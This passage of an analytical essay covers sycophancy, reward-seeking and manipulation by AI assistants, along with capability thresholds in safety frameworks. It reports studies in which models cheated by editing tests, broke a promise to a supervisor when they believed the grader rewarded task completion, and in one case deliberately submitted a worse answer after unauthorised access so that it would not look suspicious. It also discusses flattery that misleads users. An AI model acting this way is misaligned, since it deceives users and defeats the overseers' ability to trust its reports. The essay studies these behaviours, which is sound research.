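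A model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that its developers like it too. It would then do the same thing whether it wanted to please the grader or the developers. The researchers had run into this problem earlier, and giving the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences solves it.

The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task rather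 than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 in the late one.

Neither kind of habit predicts such a change. The model changed its answers after receiving new information about the grader, but no new ratings. It also became more responsive to such information as training went on, and not only on questions of honesty. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks. The checkpoints differed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, with no grader involved.

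Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to pass automated tests of its code, and the model had learned to cheat by editing the tests. A narrow habit could explain that cheating. But when Højmark and colleagues gave the model documents about the grader's preferences in code, its behaviour shifted towards those preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the model before this training. The documents never mentioned the tricks it had learned. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, similar training increased the shift from 2 points to 15. Selection for a high score had apparently made both models more sensitive to what they believed about the grader.

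These results support the defender's reply, but they come from short coding tasks and, for o3, from a single training run. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. The checkpoints came before safety training, and in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* the released o3 scored lower than two earlier checkpoints, possibly because of that training. Most importantly for flattery, the grader was a program that scores code. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the reward. They add that the same model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in chat.

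### Models of 2026 that reason about graders

Frontier models can now reason about their graders without special fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that plans could be expected to give up some of its score to avoid being caught later, but a habit would lead to this only if training had rewarded something similar.

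A model's reasoning about the grader doesn't always appear in writing. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal activity that represented the grader, and when they suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The model was therefore using the representation, which is stronger evidence of strategy than a sentence in a scratchpad.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, report that o3 and newer models came to reason more about rewards, grading and oversight during parts of their training. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic doubts that the published transcripts show this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that such reasoning is not harmful in itself, and that models rarely succeeded in cheating during the training they examined. In the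 LessWrong discussion of their post, one commenter describes models going through "mental gymnastics" to conclude that their developers wanted a misaligned action, much like the excuses in Williams and colleagues' scratchpad. Even models that can reason about graders may sometimes be reasoning to justify a habit.

The claim that selection is enough to produce manipulation can be true even though some current models clearly have a strategy at times. An assistant can flatter the woman into signing a lease out of habit, whether or not it could have planned to do so.

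To find out which mechanism produces an assistant's flattery, researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' test from code to chat. They would give one copy of the assistant documents saying that human raters love compliments and the developer wants candour, give another copy documents saying the reverse, and then ask both about the café. If both copies had clearly absorbed the documents but gave the compliment equally often, a habit would be the likelier explanation. If the compliment depended on what the raters supposedly liked, the assistant would be using its beliefs about them, and researchers could then test whether it would criticise her first to make the praise more effective.

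## Whether capability thresholds still matter for manipulation by answers

If an assistant can flatter a woman into signing a lease out of habit, it may seem pointless to ask how capable the assistant is. But developers and regulators rely on that question. Their safety rules often use a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which a risk supposedly begins or a developer has to add safeguards. The case against using such thresholds for manipulation by answers goes like this:

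1. Selection on approval can produce manipulative answers without strategic capability.
2. Selection on approval acts on ordinary assistants.
3. A capability threshold matters only if there is no manipulation below it.
4. So capability thresholds are irrelevant to manipulation by answers.

This argument is a reconstruction, as the original threshold argument was. Premise 1 is the safest, because it is only the claim that selection *can* do this. Krueger and colleagues' predictor consisted of two numbers and still learned to steer its own targets. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues used training that required a language model to plan. Someone who defines manipulation as intentional would object only to the word "manipulation".

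Premise 2 is true but too weak to support the conclusion. Selection on approval also makes assistants more accurate when raters reward accuracy, and the three public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored correction above agreement on most prompts. The conclusion follows only if ordinary assistants are trained on feedback that favours pleasing but worse answers, at least on some questions. The GPT-4o update and the high ratings for risky conversations with Claude make that likely, but how often it happens is unknown.

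Premise 3 is the weakest. Alcohol impairs drivers well below the legal limit, but the limit still matters because it marks the point where lawmakers judged the impairment too dangerous. A capability threshold could likewise be useful even if weak assistants already manipulate people a little.

### What a threshold could mark

A threshold for manipulation could mark at least four different things, and they don't all depend on the answerer's ability.

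| What the threshold marks | Answerer's ability | Raters' ability | Optimisation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation first appears | Matters little once the system can write a pleasing answer | Matters a lot | Matters a lot |
| Manipulation becomes strong | Matters a lot | Matters somewhat | Matters a lot |
| It works on people and situations unlike those in training | Matters most | Matters little | Unclear |
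| Raters stop noticing it | Matters somewhat | Matters most | Matters somewhat |

A system needs some minimum ability before it can manipulate people. A program that only prints train times can't flatter passengers. But chat assistants passed that minimum years ago, and the news aggregators that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe as weak manipulative oracles are simpler still. Above the minimum, when manipulation first appears depends mainly on which mistakes raters reward and how hard the developer optimises for their approval.

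### Larger models and sycophancy

If sycophancy only began at some high level of ability, it should be more common in larger models. Early studies seemed to show this. Shapira and colleagues cite Perez and co-authors (2022) and Wei and co-authors (2023) as finding that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. Yao and colleagues report that Wei's team found sycophancy in pretrained versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and that instruction training increased it. Perez's and Wei's teams both tested whether a model agreed with an opinion the user had stated in the prompt.

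*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend when users kept pushing. The researchers tested 17 models in five-round conversations. In one task, they told the model to defend a given position in a debate, while the user repeated the same disagreement without giving a reason. In the others, the user asked a question that assumed a stereotype or a false belief, then defended the assumption with anecdotes and appeals to what other people think. The table shows roughly how many rounds some of the models lasted on average before giving way.

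| Model | Assigned debate position | Stereotype | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |

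Larger models held out longer, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, held out longer than DeepSeek-V3. But the gains from size are large only in the debates, where a model does well simply by obeying the instruction to defend its position. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, adds that this test can't separate firmness from stubbornness, because the user never gives the model a good reason to change its position. The user in the debates also makes no claim of their own, so the model can't flatter the user by agreeing with one.

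Hong and colleagues also conclude that alignment tuning, which includes training on human preferences, makes sycophancy worse. In their debates, it did so mostly in small models. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama defended its assigned position in the first round, it still defended it in the second round 94% of the time before tuning and 45% after. For the smallest Qwen, the figure fell from 71% to 15%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama hardly changed, and the largest Qwen rose from 89% to 100%.

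De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) found a similar pattern in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study designed to separate the effects of size and tuning. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions that each model could answer, then added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. A claim from an expert changed the answer 55% of the time, and a user who was very sure changed it 47% of the time. Mentioning that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, changed it less than 1% of the time.

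In a comparison of 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using the kind of pressure that worked best on each model, the tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer. Among models with fewer than seven billion parameters, the declines in robustness after tuning were typically about 42 percentage points, and the improvements were typically about 9 points.

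Like Yao and colleagues, De Marez and colleagues separated how firmly a model prefers the right answer from how far pressure moves it. Larger tuned models were firmer and moved less. Larger base models were also firmer but moved slightly more, so they changed their answers about as often as smaller ones. Yao and colleagues checked some models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that size added little firmness to a base model. They also found that a user's suggestion still pushed the larger models, even if it changed fewer of their answers.

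Size probably protects against factual mistakes partly because a model that reliably gives the right answer produces few wrong ones for approval training to select. But knowing more doesn't remove the flattering answers to questions that no fact settles, such as whether opening a café is a good idea.

A model that can work out the right answer won't always give it, either. De Marez and colleagues cite research on thirty frontier models in which larger models were more accurate but no more honest under pressure. *SPINE* (2026) tested models in conversations of up to 25 turns and examined the reasoning that some of them write before replying. The models often gave in to the user even though their reasoning still contained the correct position. Ignorance didn't cause this, though the models may have given in for some reason other than pleasing the user.

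Small tuned models often give up right answers most easily, and greater capability helps models keep them. The threshold argument therefore has the effect of capability backwards for factual sycophancy. The results don't show that larger assistants flatter people less about their plans, poems or quarrels, where raters' preferences can have more influence.

### How strongly an answer can move people

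An assistant that can talk almost anybody into almost anything poses very different risks from one that is mildly flattering. The best evidence about how persuasive current models can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most were about British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI persuaders were recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and some older ones.

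The researchers tried hard to find people who could compete with the AI. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare, and let them choose the topics. The debaters could win up to £1,000. Many returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

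| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are measured against people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The AI was also better at raising money than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus, and talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

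These results are only indirect evidence that manipulation grows stronger with ability, because the experiments compared AI with people, not weaker models with stronger ones. There is a historical trend towards more persuasive AI, however. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that one built for debating couldn't match professional debaters.

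The AI's lead may owe more to the volume of information it gave than to any special insight into the reader. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted very well how persuasive each group was. The oracle writers feared an AI that works out each gatekeeper's weak points, but this AI didn't need to do that to beat world champions.

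A model's size is also a poor guide to its persuasiveness. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults found that scale was not one of the main factors in persuasion. In those experiments, best-of-N sampling made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as a much larger model. An answer's influence therefore depends on optimisation pressure as well as ability, so a threshold based on general ability or size could miss a small model heavily optimised for persuasion.

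The effects also faded. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. These were single conversations, but people may talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

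### Unfamiliar readers and raters who can't tell

A habit that worked on raters may fail on other people. One of Williams and colleagues' models learned to use people's favourite colour to pick which users to mislead, which would be useless outside the simulation. By contrast, a model that can predict how its reader will react can work out what would persuade a loan officer even if no loan officer took part in its training. Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest that more training can bring this kind of flexibility.

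The answerer's ability matters most here, and a threshold comes closest to what the oracle writers had in mind, though it still isn't a sharp line. If training selects a habit of complimenting people, that habit will work on many users who are unlike any of the raters, because most people like compliments. Even a very capable model's influence may not carry over equally to all users and topics. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in Britain, the United States and India, and between conversations about public policy, finance and health.

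Whether raters notice a bad answer depends at least as much on their knowledge, time and access to the sources as on the assistant. The rater who accepted an invented clause might have caught it if he'd had the lease in front of him. This kind of threshold therefore depends on both the assistant and its raters, and the same assistant can be above it on questions about leases and below it on simple arithmetic.

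People seem to be bad at detecting false claims during a conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Training that used these people's approval as a reward would do little to favor true claims.

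The raters' limits therefore also help determine when manipulation first appears. On a difficult subject, a more capable model may sooner give answers that its raters can't check reliably, but a weak model can do so just as easily if the raters have five minutes and no sources.

### Three positions

Someone could accept most of this and still say that capability thresholds are irrelevant. None of the works discussed so far defends that position in full, so the strongest argument for it is again a reconstruction. On this view, the damage depends on how often an assistant manipulates people as well as on how well it does so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very capable assistant manipulates people in one conversation in a thousand and moves their opinions by 12 points when it does. A weaker one moves opinions by only 3 points but manipulates people in one conversation in twenty. The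 weaker assistant's average effect per conversation is 0.15 points, more than twelve times the stronger one's 0.012.

Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that messages used in mass persuasion tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A popular assistant with a mild manipulative habit could therefore do more harm than an expert persuader that few people use. The defender would add that the GPT-4o update made an assistant far more flattering without any reported jump in ability, and would conclude that regulators who track ability are measuring the wrong thing.

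In the example with invented numbers, ability alone isn't enough to predict harm, but it still matters. If the weaker assistant kept its habit and became four times as persuasive, its average effect would be four times as large.

This supports a second position, that thresholds still mark where manipulation becomes severe, though no longer where it begins. Google DeepMind's approach is close to this, since its threshold concerns models that can manipulate people well enough to cause large changes in beliefs and behaviour. A more capable model can also carry a harmful habit into new situations, and its errors can be harder to catch. Gao and colleagues warn about models that can deliberately exploit their reward, which is another reason to watch for a change at higher levels of ability.

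The difficulty for this position is choosing where to set the threshold. The persuasion experiments measured how far AI exceeds various groups of people, and none of them found a level of model ability at which influence suddenly jumps. A threshold on a smooth curve can still be useful, as the legal alcohol limit for drivers is, but setting it means deciding how much harm to tolerate. The models of 2026 have already passed "better than expert persuaders", at least in text conversations, while models may take years to reach "can persuade almost anybody of almost anything", or may never reach it.

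A third position holds that flattery selected by training is a different and smaller danger than the one writers on oracle AI had in mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke come closest to this view, because they mention news aggregators only in passing. The remaining arguments for it are a reconstruction. Flattery learned this way serves no aim beyond the current answer, so the model doesn't build up goodwill for later use, coordinate across conversations, or hide the flattery from testers. Training is also unlikely to produce an elaborate message that would trick a gatekeeper unless raters reward the steps towards it. And OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days, whereas nobody could count on recalling an oracle that had persuaded someone to release it.

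Flattery learned from approval and a strategic attempt to escape seem to be different kinds of danger. Whether flattery is the smaller one depends on what one counts, since it is hard to weigh flattery that reaches a great many people every day against an escape that may never happen. They may also be connected. If Højmark and colleagues' results for coding carry over to chat, training that selects for flattery could eventually produce the strategic capability that the oracle writers feared.

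Armstrong and O'Rourke set the easier cases aside because they expected a solution for the hardest case to cover them. It does so only if the easier cases are versions of the same problem. For flattery, the expectation holds for their counterfactual oracle but not for their low-bandwidth one.

The second of the three positions fits the evidence best, provided that its thresholds measure influence on people directly. General ability and model size are poor substitutes, because they can rise while factual sycophancy falls, and a small model can become persuasive through selection alone. But falling below a severity threshold does not show that an assistant is safe to talk to.

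### Manipulation in current safety rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the rule that most directly uses a capability threshold for manipulation. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the framework's third version. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level "exploratory".

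Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary. The new version still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Misuse implies that somebody uses the model to manipulate others, as when a campaign tries to mislead voters. Nobody is misusing an assistant that flatters its own user because raters liked flattery. The framework has a separate section on misalignment, but the levels in it cover a model's stealth, awareness of its own situation and ability to do AI research. A flattery habit needs none of these, so it doesn't fit naturally under either heading.

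OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's capability thresholds, tracked persuasion until April 2025. OpenAI then removed the category and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. It released the flattering GPT-4o update the same month. Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the update, because the category concerned how well a model could change people's minds, and the update's fault was that it agreed with them too readily.

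The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Under it, developers of the most capable models agree to assess systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues say that the code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Such a definition could cover a habit learned from approval, because an outcome is equally harmful whether or not the model planned it. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques can likewise apply without intent. But the code's safety commitments apply only to the most capable models, so they leave out smaller assistants, which may be more sycophantic.

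Focusing on severe harm and very capable models is practical because studies with thousands of participants are expensive, and no company can run one for every small update. A developer may reasonably save them for models that could do the most damage. But a model that stays below the capability threshold may still manipulate people.

### Testing the assistant and testing the feedback

In a test of maximum ability, evaluators tell the model to persuade people as hard as it can and measure how much their views change. Such a test would easily miss a habit learned from approval, because an assistant that flatters everyone about their plans may be bad at changing minds on request. A very persuasive assistant may also never try to persuade anyone unless asked.

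Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recognise the problem and measure *efficacy* and *propensity* separately. Efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, and propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, such as exploiting a person's biases or misrepresenting information. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. Participants gave an opinion, discussed the subject with the model for at least five turns, then gave their opinion again and decided whether to commit to an action or commit money. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

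The model had a hidden goal in both experimental conditions. In one, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative cues to reach the goal. In the other, they didn't mention such cues and told it not to deceive the participant. The frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer can't infer either one by measuring the other.

Propensity is closer to what we want to know about a habit selected by training. But a flattery habit appears when nobody has given the assistant a goal, so neither condition tests for it. A test would require another group of participants, who bring ordinary requests to the deployed assistant while it has only its usual instructions. Those requests would have to closely resemble real ones, because Williams and colleagues' models behaved well on standard tests that lacked the cues the models had learned to respond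 to.

A developer could also test the feedback before training on it, even with a weak or unfinished model. For the café question, the base policy would write many answers to users who have made their hopes clear, and people with the relevant knowledge would judge which answers are pleasing but worse. The raters or the reward model would then score the same answers. If the worse answers score higher, training is likely to make them more common, and the developer could use the formulas from Shapira and colleagues to predict roughly how much.

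Shapira and colleagues point out that such a gap means different things for different rewards. If an automatic check of a mathematical proof scores wrong answers higher, the check is faulty and needs repair. If a reward learned from people's choices scores wrong answers higher, the gap may reflect what those people prefer, and the developer would have to change who rates the answers, what the raters can see, or how much their ratings count.

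As part of the test, half the raters could judge answers about the lease with the document in front of them, and half without it. If the answer with the invented clause wins only among those who can't see the lease, the developer knows that its appeal depends on raters being unable to check it. Users could also rate some answers twice, first immediately and then a few weeks after acting on them. A large difference would be a reason not to train on the first rating alone, though users who have come to believe something false may be just as pleased the second time.

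The average score is not enough. Strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring answers, so the developer has to look at these separately. When only 2% of users reward bad advice, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, their ratings barely change the average. The test would then have to compare groups of users, which is difficult if the developer doesn't know what distinguishes them.

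A test of the feedback would also miss habits that come from elsewhere, such as the deference already present in base models, and mild flattery that looks harmless in the ratings can generalise to something worse. So the developer still has to test the trained assistant, and only a study with people can show how much its answers influence them. But a feedback test is easy enough to repeat whenever the reward changes. OpenAI could have run one before its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, even though no capability threshold would have required it.
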